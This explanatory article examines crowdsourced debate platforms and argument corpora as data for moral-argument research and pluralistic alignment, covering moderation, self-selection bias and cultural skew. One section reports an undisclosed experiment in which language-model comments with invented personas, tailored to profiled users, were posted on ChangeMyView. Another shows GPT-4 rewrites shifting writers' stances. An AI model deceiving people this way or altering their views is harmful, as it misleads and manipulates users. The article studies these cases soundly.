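# Crowdsourced debate platforms as training and evaluation data on moral argument

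## What debate platforms and argument corpora record

A debate platform is a public website where users post arguments for and against a stated claim under the site's rules. Well-known examples are Kialo, Debate.org and ChangeMyView, a forum on the discussion site Reddit. Their users argue about abortion, the death penalty and free healthcare, but also about superheroes. Over the past decade, researchers have copied these debates in bulk and turned them into argument corpora, which are collections of arguments prepared for research, usually with labels that a program can read. For other corpora, paid workers, experts or language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) wrote the arguments to order.

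Much of the interest in the moral part of this material comes from AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. People's values conflict, so one branch of the field, pluralistic alignment, tries to design systems that serve people with different values. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) uses three versions of that aim from earlier work by Sorensen and colleagues. Under Overton pluralism, a model asked about abortion presents the whole range of reasonable views. Under steerable pluralism, a user can direct the model to answer from a chosen set of values, such as a Catholic's. Under distributional pluralism, if many people ask the model the question, the proportions of its answers for and against should match those of views in a population.

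Debates seem a natural source for such work because they already contain disagreement. The usual alternatives are opinion surveys and hand-labelled collections, which Nie and colleagues note are expensive to extend to new topics.

### Why developers want moral arguments

Language models improved quickly at mathematics and programming in part because a program can check whether an answer is right. Answers to ethical questions can't be checked this way. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) class ethical questions, along with those about free will and consciousness, as conceptual questions, on which people can make progress by weighing arguments even though nobody has access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it. They propose grading the arguments rather than the conclusions.

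Utilitarianism is roughly the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. It is very hard to say whether it is the best moral theory. But suppose Alice defends it, and Bob objects that it clashes with strong intuitions in cases like the trolley problem, where someone can save several people by causing the death of one. He also objects that it runs into trouble when the amounts of good at stake are infinite. If Alice said at the start that she was only talking about finite cases, the second objection is close to irrelevant, and people can see that whether or not they accept utilitarianism.

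Cooper and colleagues concede that they can give little theoretical justification for this idea. They observe that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, while textbooks are full of arguments that both sides consider important. That seems right, but the further step, from judging arguments well to reaching better moral conclusions, has less support. They note only that people typically use arguments to reach moral conclusions.

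One item in their dataset illustrates the distinction between descriptive and normative claims, which matters for all debate data. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The first premise is descriptive, which here means that it is about what somebody judges to be right, while the conclusion is about what is right and so is normative. The flaw is in the second premise, which supports the conclusion only if it means that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three raters gave a critique that identified this flaw an overall score between 0.95 and 1. A critique that faulted the first premise got at most 0.05.

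A debate archive records what users posted and how they voted. This data is descriptive, so a developer who wants to use it to decide what a model ought to say also needs a premise about when those users are right, which no number of debates can supply.

Expert ratings are also slow to produce. Cooper and colleagues collected 1,458 ratings of 951 critiques. Each rating took 5 to 15 minutes, even for short texts, and one of the six raters did nearly two thirds of the work. Unpaid users of debate platforms have already written hundreds of thousands of arguments and done some of the labelling.

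Developers can use debates to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until its output comes closer to the texts or labels in the data. In *Towards Complex Debate Understanding*, Brouat, Surdeanu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on Kialo debates to predict how users would vote on each claim. According to Boing Boing's *Reddit's wonderful "Change My View" forum launches its own independent website* (2019), Google's Jigsaw unit trained comment-ranking tools on ChangeMyView threads, where users mark the posts that changed their minds. A model trained this way can pick up any slant in the data.

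To test a model, researchers show it a claim and a reply, ask whether the reply supports or opposes the claim, and count how often its answer matches the stored label. Testing doesn't change the model, so errors in the data affect only the score. Researchers can use the same archive for training and testing if they keep part of it out of training, because a high score means little if the model has already seen the answers.

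### One claim on Kialo

Kialo opened in August 2017 and still operates. A user starts a discussion with a thesis, and other users reply to the thesis or to earlier replies. Each reply is marked pro or con and answers exactly one earlier post, so the discussion forms an argument tree.

A claim is the statement in dispute, a premise is a reason someone gives about it, and a premise's stance is whether it supports the claim (pro) or opposes it (con). In Kialo's tree, a post is usually both a premise about the post above it and a claim that the posts below it support or oppose.

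Agarwal, Joglekar and colleagues (2022), in *GraphNLI*, reproduce part of a Kialo tree about abortion. Three of its posts, as data, look like this:

| Text | Answers | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Pregnant people should have the right to choose abortion | nothing: this is the thesis | none |
| (2) Access to legal abortion improves the health and safety of women | 1 | pro |
| (3) When abortion is easily available, it incentivises irresponsible behaviour | 2 | con |

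The full record of each post also includes its votes, when it was posted and edited, and some details of the author's account. Most text from the web comes with much less information. The stance label is especially valuable because researchers using other sites have to pay people to label the arguments, usually several people per argument. On Kialo, the person who posts a reply labels its stance, and moderators correct the label.

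Kialo's record omits nearly everything about the person who wrote an argument. Whoever wrote post 3 may have been certain or may have been trying out the idea, but the short sentences that survive on Kialo sound equally confident in both cases. The record has no field for the writer's religion or age, or for whether she has ever been pregnant. It also does not establish that she opposes abortion, because Kialo users often write counterpoints to their own contributions, so an argument's stance may not be its author's. Nor does the record include people who read the whole tree, and perhaps changed their minds, but left without clicking on anything.

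The stance label also records a post's position on its parent rather than on the thesis. Post 3 is a con because it opposes post 2, and it is on the anti-abortion side only because post 2 was on the other side. A con under post 3 would usually support the thesis. Boschi, Young and colleagues (2021) point out in *Who has the last word?* that a pro, likewise, need not favour the thesis. Anyone who wants all the arguments for legal abortion has to trace each post back to the top, because a program that only collects the pros will get arguments from both sides.

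### How moderation shapes the text

Kialo's text has its particular style because the site's rules remove most other kinds of writing. On the main site, newcomers can at first only suggest claims. Kialo Edu's *Suggesting Claims*, a help page for the classroom version of the platform, explains that a suggestion stays invisible to other participants until an administrator accepts it. Kialo Edu's *Types of Mark* lists eight complaints that a user can lodge against a claim. Some concern manners or clarity, and others concern logic: the post is not a claim, has no support, is unrelated to the post above, belongs elsewhere in the tree, or contains more than one claim and should probably be split.

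These rules make the data clean. Boschi and colleagues chose Kialo because its moderation let them treat every comment as a self-contained argument with a reliable label, which they could not have done with Twitter or Reddit. But the rules also lead to short claims with little detail. Kialo limits a claim to 500 characters, and the 762 Kialo opinions in PERSPECTRA average 14 words. One of them, in a debate about a right to basic healthcare, says only that a doctor shortage could occur if everyone has healthcare.

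Nie and colleagues found such claims too far from ordinary talk for their purposes. They retrieved Reddit comments on the same topics and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each Kialo opinion five times in the style of those comments, at about 100 words each. On a sample of 100, human checkers gave the rewrites an average of 4.92 out of 5 for faithfulness and 4.42 for naturalness. Because GPT-4o took the tone from Reddit, the tone of the rewrites isn't evidence of how the Kialo writers felt.

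The duplicate flag has a larger effect than the other seven marks. Users can flag a claim as a duplicate, and Kialo displays hints about possible duplicates, so that each argument enters a discussion only once. This makes discussions easier to read, but it also removes rough evidence of how common an argument is, because an argument that occurs to almost everybody takes up a single post, just like one that occurred to a single user.

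Votes could in principle restore some of the missing information. Kialo Edu's *About Voting* describes how users rate a claim's impact from 0 to 4, which combines how true or convincing the claim is with how relevant it is to the post above. But voting is off by default in new discussions, so those whose owners never turned it on have no votes.

### The Kialo crawls and their balance

Researchers get Kialo data mostly by crawling the site with a program that copies its pages. Boschi and colleagues collected 1,560 discussions as of 28 January 2020, which they estimated was almost everything public on the site. They removed discussions with fewer than twenty posts and those with empty or deleted text, which left 1,511. The mean size is 204 arguments and the median is 68, so a few very large discussions supply much of the text. A change to Kialo's software in January 2020 stopped the crawler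 from working.

In *From Construction to Application*, Sahitaj, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2024) built KialoPrime from a later and larger crawl of 6,818 Kialo discussions. They kept the 5,687 in English, which contain 636,213 claims. Kialo has no neutral label. To help a model learn to recognise unrelated statements, the researchers paired claims at random from different discussions and labelled the pairs neutral. These make up a third of the dataset's 1,088,801 pairs.

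Both crawls contain nearly equal numbers of pro and con replies. Boschi and colleagues found that in the vast majority of trees, between 40 and 60 percent of replies support the post they answer. KialoPrime has 372,501 supporting replies and 353,367 attacking ones, so 51 percent are supporting. The page layout may explain some of this balance, because the two sides appear in adjacent columns and an empty column is easy to notice.

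The figure counts replies by whether they support their parent, so it does not show that half the arguments in a tree favour the thesis. If a thesis has four pros and one con, and users have attached three further cons to that con, four of the eight replies support their parent but seven favour the thesis. The figure also does not count people, so it cannot show how opinion divides among Kialo's users or in a wider population.

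### Debate.org and ChangeMyView

Debate.org, which dates from 2007, had a format closer to a school debating contest. Two users took opposite sides of a proposition and exchanged arguments over several rounds, and other members voted on the result. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation*, collected 78,376 of these debates from October 2007 to November 2017, with 606,102 comments and 199,210 votes. Voters awarded three points for more convincing arguments, two for more reliable sources, and one each for better conduct and for better spelling and grammar. They also stated which side they agreed with before and after the debate.

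The archive is unusual for its user profiles. It covers 45,348 users, who could enter their age, gender, education, income, religion and political ideology, and take a position on 48 "big issues" such as abortion, the death penalty and gay marriage. These profiles include much of what a Kialo record lacks, but Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* that most of the demographic data is missing.

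By the time they wrote, the site had shut down, but researchers still use its archive to test new models. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) turns 5,376 of the old debates into conversations with a language model. It keeps each debater's first substantive message word for word and lightly rewrites later ones so that they address the model instead of the original opponent. The arguments are at least nine years old, so they predate the pandemic and ChatGPT.

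On ChangeMyView, active since January 2013, a user posts a view and the reasons for it, and others try to change the user's mind. If a reply succeeds, the poster awards it a delta (the character ∆) and explains what changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard. Moderators require opening posts to have at least 500 characters, which is the maximum for a Kialo claim, and posters must reply promptly to their challengers. Posters must also hold the view they post, whereas Kialo users may not believe the claims they write.

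*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) provides the standard early copy of the forum, with 20,626 discussions and about 1.26 million posts from the forum's creation to the late summer of 2015. The researchers used 18,363 discussions to develop their methods and kept the rest, from roughly the final four months, for testing. In one thread, the poster argues that people should be allowed to drive at any speed as long as they are not reckless. Two challengers object in full paragraphs, and one of them acts out a courtroom quarrel over who was to blame for a crash. Posts like these preserve hesitation and tone in a way that entries on Kialo cannot.

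ChangeMyView replies are unstructured. A reply may concede one point, attack another and make a joke, and the data doesn't separate the three. Even the record of deltas depends on researchers' choices. Any user whose view has changed may award a delta (The Next Web, 2019), but Tan and colleagues counted only those from the original poster and dropped threads whose poster had since deleted the account.

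### Digests and arguments written to order

Debatepedia, Debatewise and idebate publish digests that set out the main points for and against a question, without opponents taking turns. Debatepedia was defunct by 2022, but the research collection args.me includes its text along with that of the other two. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) tests models on 21,193 arguments from Debatepedia, 13,751 from Debatewise and 13,048 from idebate. Digests are useful for checking whether a model can tell pro from con, but they contain almost no information about who believes the arguments or whom they persuade.

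Researchers who want more control commission the text. IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs contains about 30,000 short arguments, rated for quality, that paid contributors wrote for or against set topics. Cooper and colleagues' critiques also belong in this group, although they come from mixed sources and language models wrote about half of them.

Some recent corpora contain only machine-written arguments. *GRASP* (2026) introduces StructDebate, a set of 7,000 arguments on 50 real debate motions, all written by five language models. 2,000 of the arguments stand alone, and 5,000 come from ten-turn debates that a model held with itself. The set has equal numbers of pro and con arguments by design. The method suits its stated purpose, which is to study how arguments attack and defend one another without differences in style. The set is not evidence of what people think about a moral question, because none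 of its arguments expresses a real person's view.

### Picking out the moral debates

These platforms cover many subjects besides ethics. The categories on Debate.org included movies, music and travel. Kialo has hosted a debate on the ultimate fighting hero from any fandom, and PERSPECTRA includes the question of whether the Marvel universe is better than DC's. Researchers who want moral arguments have to pick them out, and the methods for doing so are fairly crude.

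The easiest way to identify moral debates is to rely on Kialo's own tags. In the 2020 crawl, ethics was the second most common of 1,120 tags, after politics. However, the users who start discussions choose the tags, and one discussion can have several. Sahitaj and colleagues instead used software to group the KialoPrime discussions by the wording of their descriptions. The largest group, with 741 discussions, concerned ethics, law and society, while 399 discussions concerned entertainment, sports and games. But one would also expect moral disagreement in the groups on religion and philosophy (633 discussions), gender and sexuality (422), and climate, environment and animals (310). About a thousand more discussions fitted no group.

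Selecting debates by hand is more careful but much slower. Rescala and colleagues started with debates in Debate.org's politics category that had at least two complete rounds, at least three votes and arguments of reasonably similar length from each side. They then removed 199 that were trolling, were in the wrong category or had no disagreement that could be stated clearly. They wrote a new proposition for each of the remaining 833 because users' titles were often unclear. For example, a debate titled only "Abortion" became "Abortion should be illegal." They were studying political persuasion, so their dataset would need more sorting before it could be used to study moral argument. It includes debates that aren't mainly moral, such as one on whether to keep the electoral college, and omits moral debates that users filed under religion or society.

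Even a clearly moral debate contains many claims that aren't moral. In Kialo's healthcare discussion, the thesis that all people in the US should have a right to basic healthcare is normative, but the con about a doctor shortage is a forecast that a health economist could check without taking a view on rights.

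## Who takes part, and how self-selection skews the data

Users of Debate.org and ChangeMyView decide for themselves whether to take part, which topics to argue about, such as abortion, and which side to take. The bias that arises from these choices is called self-selection. An opinion enters an argument corpus only if its holder joins the site, enters a debate on the topic, takes a side, and stays active long enough for researchers to keep the record. At each step, people with one opinion may drop out more often than people with another.

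The selection effects at each choice multiply. Suppose the public is evenly split on whether to ban hunting, and supporters of a ban are 1.2 times as likely as opponents to continue at each choice. After four choices, supporters are about 2.1 times as likely to be in the data, and 67 percent of the recorded users favour a ban. Nobody can check such a ratio from the archive alone, because it does not record the people who dropped out.

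### Joining the site

Users of Debate.org left most of their profile fields blank, and some of what they entered is false. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2020), in *Argument from Old Man's View*, found more than 200 users with an age of 118.

In the same study, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth divided writers into younger and older groups at age 23, the cutoff that made the two groups as equal as possible. They calculated ages as of 2017, but the debates go back to 2007, so many users were younger when they wrote. If the people who gave a birthday are typical, much of the moral argument on Debate.org comes from teenagers and students.

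The evidence on sex, ethnicity and religion is thinner. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth report that some groups wrote far fewer arguments than others. Their results for women and for black users were less stable than those for the whole site, as one would expect if there was less text to analyse. The demographic fields that Rescala and colleagues list don't include country, but the site's 48 "big issues" include the electoral college, Medicaid and Barack Obama, so it was evidently aimed at Americans.

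Users' answers on those issues make politics the best documented trait. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, November 2026) uses these answers, together with the ideology that users declared, to classify the debaters in 5,376 debates about politics and economics. It classes 42.1 percent as left, 28.5 percent as right and 2.7 percent as radical right. The last figure is low partly because users had to both identify as conservative and give extreme answers on the issues to count as radical right. Even with the radical right included, the right makes up only 31.2 percent of debaters, which is still less than the left.

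Reddit has no comparable profiles, so information about its users comes from surveys. The Pew Research Center reported in early 2016 that about seven in ten Americans who got news on Reddit were men and about six in ten were under 30. Nearly half called themselves liberal and 13 percent conservative. The survey covers Reddit's news readers rather than ChangeMyView's posters, but it dates from just after the standard ChangeMyView corpus ends in 2015. Reddit use has since grown from about 4 percent of American adults to about a quarter in Pew's 2025 survey, so the old profile is not a reliable guide to recent threads. ChangeMyView's posters are also self-selected, because they have to be willing to hear that they are wrong.

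### Choosing a topic and a side

Users of a debate site choose which debates to enter. *PAKT* (Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues, 2024) covers 24,646 arguments on 140 controversial questions from a part of Debate.org where users answered yes or no and explained why. In each category, the participation rates of left-wing and right-wing users differed by at most about 3 percentage points.

This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only authors who made their ideology public, and profiles of any kind exist for just 7,001 of the arguments. The categories are also broad, so two groups can take part in debates about society at the same rate while one argues about gay marriage and the other about welfare. Data on any single question is limited. Plenz and colleagues have 409 arguments on whether to ban animal hunting, with 46 percent in favour, but only 17 of the authors had disclosed an ideology. We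 don't know whether the rest were mostly hunters, vegetarians or students writing for an assignment.

Yes-or-no questions and two-person debates require participants to take a side, which also excludes people who are undecided or think the answer depends on the case. The side participants choose affects which values appear in the arguments. For *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025) paid 234 people in India and the United States to comment on threads about same-sex marriage or Islam, assigning the threads at random so that nobody picked the topic. They then labelled the values in each comment with categories from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition, security and universalism (roughly, concern for everybody's welfare).

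Tradition made up 31.9 percent of the values that opponents of same-sex marriage expressed in comments and 8.9 percent of those that supporters expressed. Indian participants appealed to tradition more than Americans did, but only stance had an effect in a statistical model that included both country and stance. If opponents stay away from a debate, the corpus loses most of its arguments from tradition as well as some votes on one side.

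### Staying long enough to be recorded

A small group of regulars supplies much of the data. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, turned votes on Debate.org into statements that a user agrees or disagrees with a proposition. They started with 192,307 statements from 40,280 users. They needed some history for each person, so they dropped everyone with fewer than five statements. That left 5,775 users, or 14 percent, who accounted for about 62 percent of the statements.

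Votes are spread just as unevenly across debates. Lee and colleagues report in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models* (2024) that most debates drew very few voters while some drew hundreds. A model trained on individual votes therefore learns mainly from popular debates and habitual voters.

Researchers often worsen this skew for good technical reasons. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022), which models how individual audience members respond to arguments, kept only debates that involved at least one voter who had responded to ten or more debates, and removed those that ended in a tie or a forfeit. Each step makes the statistics more stable but the sample less representative of casual visitors who vote once and never come back.

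### Why a large archive can mislead

Distortions from self-selection don't necessarily average out, even with 45,000 users. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed why in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018).

Give each person in the population a number Y for their opinion, 1 if they agree with a claim and 0 if they disagree. Give each person another number R, 1 if they are in the data and 0 if they aren't. The share of the population in the data, f, is the average of R, and the average opinion in the data is the average of R × Y divided by f. Subtract the population's true average opinion, and the remainder is the covariance of R and Y divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). So:

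error of the sample mean = correlation between taking part and opinion × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation of opinion

This is an identity, which means that it holds for every dataset without any assumption about how people came to be in it.

Suppose a site has 45,000 users from a population of 100 million that is evenly split on some moral question. Then f is 0.00045, √((1 − f)/f) is about 47, and the standard deviation of opinion is 0.5. If the correlation between taking part and agreeing is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 47 × 0.5, or about 0.12, so about 62 percent of the site's users agree, compared with 50 percent of the population. A random sample of n people is typically off by 0.5/√n, which equals 0.12 when n is about 18. The 45,000 users are therefore about as informative about public opinion as 18 people picked at random, although the usual formula for a poll of 45,000 would give a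 margin of error of about half a percentage point.

The correlation in this example is only 0.005 because almost nobody in the population joins the site, yet people who agree are 1.6 times as likely to join as people who disagree (5.6 in every 10,000 against 3.4). That difference is plausible for a website. Among the debaters that Elbouanani and colleagues classified, there were about 1.5 on the left for every one on the right. Growth alone wouldn't reduce the error, which would still be 12 points if the site attracted ten times as many users in the same proportions.

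The identity concerns averages and proportions, so it matters most for distributional pluralism, where a model's answers should match the spread of opinion in a population. Someone who only wants to list the arguments about hunting needs just one user to make each argument. But a group that never joined the site may have arguments that nobody else posted.

### Reweighting and missing profiles

Pollsters usually correct unbalanced samples by weighting the answers. Suppose women are half the population but only a fifth of a site's users, and 70 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men on the site agree with some claim. Overall, 46 percent of users agree. Counting each woman's answer 2.5 times and each man's 0.625 times gives each group half the total weight and raises the estimate to 55 percent.

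Weighting the data by sex requires knowing each user's sex and the share of each sex in the population. It also assumes that the women who joined have the same opinions as the women who didn't, and likewise for the men. The Debate.org archive doesn't give the sex of most users. Dropping everyone with an incomplete profile doesn't solve the problem, because people who state their religion publicly may well differ from those who keep it private. Weighting by several traits at once also leaves few people in each group. If one divides the 17 authors with a known ideology in the hunting debate by sex and age as well, a single person may have to represent all older conservative women, or there may be nobody in that group to weight. Kialo has no user traits to weight by.

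Even complete profiles would be of limited help, because they may not predict opinions very well. Malone and colleagues asked nine small language models to guess users' stances on Debate.org. Without any information about the user, the models averaged 50.5 on a scale where guessing gives about 50. With the demographic profile, they averaged 56.0. They did best on religion, where the profile raised the score from 50.0 to 63.1, but it made their guesses about entertainment slightly worse. Stronger models might get more out of the same profiles. But to the extent that opinions vary within a demographic group, weighting the groups correctly does not remove most of the self-selection bias.

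### Replaying debates with real and generated users

When the data lacks the right mix of people, researchers can try to generate it. Elbouanani and colleagues did so after running into the limits of Debate.org. To test whether language models are equally receptive to people with different politics, they asked a model for its view of a proposition, then had a user argue with it for up to five turns. Four other models classified each reply as challenging, qualifying, accepting or amplifying the user's argument. The researchers count accepting and amplifying as adoption, and on a sample of replies, the four models' adoption labels agreed closely with those of human annotators.

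The first experiment used the old debaters as its users. Models challenged them in 62.8 percent of final replies, and challenged right-wing users much more often than left-wing ones. After adjustment for the debater's apparent expertise, style, side and other factors, models were 7.6 percentage points more likely to adopt a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's. The gap between left-wing and radical-right users was 12.6 points.

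To check whether the models were simply giving in to whoever was talking, the researchers also let them read both debaters in the same conversation, and the ordering stayed the same. Models preferred the left-wing debater in 61.3 percent of the comparisons that involved one, and the radical right debater in 24.5 percent. They agreed with the original human voters about the winner only 56.9 percent of the time.

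The archive could not show why. It had few radical right users, only 3.1 percent of messages seemed expert, and 88.9 percent relied mainly on reasoning rather than emotional appeals or rhetorical questions. Of 45 possible combinations of politics, expertise and style, ten never occurred and another 12 had fewer than 30 messages. Only 362 of 7,075 conversations lasted five turns. If 2.7 percent of those came from the radical right, the fifth-turn result for that group rests on about ten debaters. Above all, the debaters chose their own topics, sides and arguments, so no statistical adjustment could show what would have happened if a conservative and a socialist had made the same case.

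The second experiment used language models to play the users, with politics, expertise and style assigned in equal numbers across the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire. In one version, the generated user took whichever side followed from its assigned politics. This table gives the percentage of arguments that models had adopted by the fifth turn:

| User's politics | Debate.org users | Generated users choosing their side |
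|---|---|---|
| Radical left | 37.3 | 70.9 |
| Left | 39.0 | 81.9 |
| Centre | 28.1 | 63.8 |
| Right | 15.5 | 37.4 |
| Radical right | 3.3 | 18.6 |

Models gave in far more often to the generated users than to the earlier debaters, probably because the generated users kept pressing the same point. The earlier debaters were writing to another person and often moved on. But the groups rank in the same order in both cases.

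In the other version, every political type had to defend both sides of each proposition. For instance, the radical left and radical right both argued against the idea that a company's only social responsibility is to deliver profits to its shareholders, with the left citing worker exploitation and the right citing national industry and sovereignty. The adjusted gap between left and right shrank from 36.5 points to 13.6. The two versions differ in other ways, but the drop suggests that well over half of the original gap arose because left-wing users tended to pick sides that the models already favoured.

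A gap remained when the user defended the conservative side, with models adopting 37.0 percent of the arguments from left-wing users and 10.8 percent of those from the radical right. The generated users never stated their politics, so the models were reacting to the reasoning, and it would be hasty to call the gap prejudice against a kind of person. An ethnonationalist argument for a policy may deserve to be adopted less often than a social democratic argument for the same policy, so equal adoption isn't obviously the right target.

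The researchers also tested whether training text could change the models' preference for left over right. They took 52,304 political articles that exist both in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and trained copies of the same models on one version or the other. For the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the advantage of left over right was 16.2 points before training, 13.1 after Wikipedia and −1.2 after Grokipedia. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 14.3, 8.6 and 0.1. The smaller model's −1.2 is too close to zero to be sure of the reversal the paper reports. The test does show that a fairly small amount of one-sided text can largely remove the preference. The study covers only open models from the Qwen and Llama families, so proprietary chatbots may behave differently.

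### Social bias in the text

An uneven membership might also affect how people on these sites write about others. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth looked for social bias in the text of Debate.org, ChangeMyView and the Internet Argument Corpus, a collection from several smaller forums. On each corpus, they trained a program that represents every word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words that appear in similar contexts. Then they measured, for example, whether men's names were closer to career words and women's names closer to family words than the reverse. A score of 0 means no difference, and the maximum is 2.

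Debate.org scored 1.28 on the careers test and 1.31 on one that measures how strongly male terms are associated with science and female terms with the arts. White American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with scores between 0.41 and 0.58 on three tests. ChangeMyView scored about the same as Debate.org on careers but only 0.46 on science. The Internet Argument Corpus was the least biased on average.

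For comparison, a model trained on a broad crawl of the web scored between 1.38 and 1.58 for ethnicity and 1.87 for careers. Most of the debate sites' scores were closer to those of a model whose makers had tried to remove such bias. So people arguing on debate sites seem to write with less bias than people on the web at large, although Debate.org's science score is slightly worse than the web model's.

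The measurements are unreliable because the names are rare. On average, the white American names in one test appeared about 55 times as often as the African American ones, and the results for women's names partly reflect what users thought of Sarah Palin. The scores also don't show that the site's membership caused the bias. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth found that male terms were more strongly associated with mathematics in posts by women (1.05) than in posts by men (0.84). Results for such subgroups are even less reliable, but they don't suggest that recruiting more women would remove the association.

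### Comments written or edited by AI

All of this assumes that a person wrote each post, which has not always been true on ChangeMyView. In April 2025, its moderators announced that University of Zurich researchers had secretly run an experiment there, using several accounts to post more than 1,700 comments written by language models over about four months. Some comments included invented personal histories. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a model first used the earlier posts of the person it was answering to guess their age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics.

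Neither the users nor the moderators had consented, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it, that asking for consent would have ruined the experiment, and that society needed to know how persuasive such systems are. The moderators didn't accept that these reasons justified experimenting on users who had come to discuss their views with other people. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish.

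A draft reported that the AI comments changed minds at three to six times the rate of human ones. That figure is hard to judge without a published paper, but the accounts did collect more than a hundred deltas. In any copy of the forum from those months that still includes the accounts, an invented rape victim looks just like a real one, and deltas mark some of the invented testimony as especially convincing.

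Open use of AI for editing may change the data more than secret bots do. In the second part of their study, Shahid and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite people's comments on same-sex marriage and Islam to make them more constructive. They told it which side each writer was on, but the rewrites still contained fewer conservative values and more benevolence and universalism, and opponents' comments often became neutral or even supportive. One Indian participant wrote that gay marriage would affect the country's heritage and culture, and GPT-4 changed this to say that legalisation wouldn't necessarily affect either. When other people compared the two versions without knowing their origin, opponents of same-sex marriage or Islam found the human text closer to their values, while supporters preferred the rewrite. These results cover one older model and two topics, and newer models may follow a writer's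 stance more faithfully.

People still have good reasons to use such tools. In a related experiment, *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues, 2025) found that readers judged comments written with AI help more constructive than unaided ones, and that most writers were satisfied with the result. If readers reward these comments, opinions that survive editing will be over-represented even when people who hold other opinions have taken part, which adds to the skew from self-selection.

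AI text also contains fewer different arguments. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares essays by people and by language models on 195 New York Times debates. Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the people's main arguments occurred only once, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. The newspaper's contributors aren't typical forum users, but in *Ronaldo's a poser!* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025), football fans who debated with help from ChatGPT also produced posts that resembled one another in content. For someone who searches debates for rare moral arguments, this loss of variety may matter more than any shift in the average opinion.

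The share of text on these sites that now comes from AI is uncertain. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2025), Sun, Zhang and colleagues ran a detector on posts from January 2022 to October 2024. The share it flagged rose from about 2 percent to 39 percent on the question site Quora, but only from 1.3 to 2.5 percent on Reddit. ChatGPT didn't exist in January 2022, so most of that first 1.3 percent was probably false alarms, and the real increase on Reddit may have been little more than one percentage point. However, the estimate is two years old and covers Reddit as a whole, and a detector can miss a comment that a person drafted and a model polished. Plenz and colleagues report that Debate.org went offline on 5 June 2022, almost six months before ChatGPT appeared, so its arguments were almost certainly written by people.

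## Cultural and language skew

Culture affects which questions people consider debatable. Debate.org's "big issues," for example, have an American slant. Culture also affects the reasons people offer and the categories researchers use to describe those reasons. Language can narrow the data further, as when Sahitaj and colleagues kept only Kialo's English discussions.

*Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) introduced Webis-ArgValues-22, a dataset of 5,270 arguments labeled with the values they appeal to. The researchers wanted to cover several cultures and used territory as a stand-in for culture, but 5,020 of the arguments (95 percent) came from the United States, with 100 from China, 100 from India and 50 from Africa. Existing argument collections were almost entirely Western, so the researchers had to gather the non-US arguments themselves,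 from websites that students from those places had recommended as authentic.

Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2024), in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, extended the collection to 9,324 arguments from six sources:

| Source | Description | Arguments | Share | Separate claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs | Arguments by paid contributors | 7,368 | 79.0% | 71 |
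| Conference on the Future of Europe | Online forum for proposals about the EU | 1,098 | 11.8% | 431 |
| Group Discussion Ideas | Indian site with pros and cons on topics in the news | 399 | 4.3% | 93 |
| Nahj al-Balagha | Islamic sermons, letters and sayings | 279 | 3.0% | 81 |
| Zhihu | Chinese question-and-answer site | 100 | 1.1% | 12 |
| The New York Times | Editorials about the pandemic | 80 | 0.9% | 80 |

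The share of arguments from outside the United States rose from 5 to 20 percent, but more than half of that 20 percent is European. The share from outside both the United States and Europe rose only from 5 to 8 percent, and the new version has no African source.

### Which questions people debate

IBM's contributors wrote 79 percent of the arguments, but these cover 9 percent of the claims because the contributors all wrote about the same 71 topics, which researchers had set. More than half of the claims come from the European forum, where anyone could submit a proposal.

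The topics also differ in kind. IBM's include whether to end economic sanctions and whether to adopt an austerity regime. Zhihu users argued about whether to crack down on unreasonably high incomes, and several of their arguments mention the "996" system of working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, which the researchers had to explain to their American annotators. One claim from the Nahj al-Balagha is that we should help the poor in secret. A list of policy motions would probably leave out this kind of question about how to be a good person, so a model trained on such a list may see hundreds of arguments about austerity and none about whether to give in secret.

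### Which values appear in each source

This table gives the percentage of arguments from each source that appeal to some of the 54 values in the dataset:

| Value | IBM | Europe | India | Zhihu | Nahj al-Balagha | New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be just | 25.2 | 23.2 | 22.1 | 18.0 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| Have a stable society | 19.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 30.0 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| Have a comfortable life | 18.5 | 15.8 | 25.1 | 26.0 | 12.9 | 7.5 |
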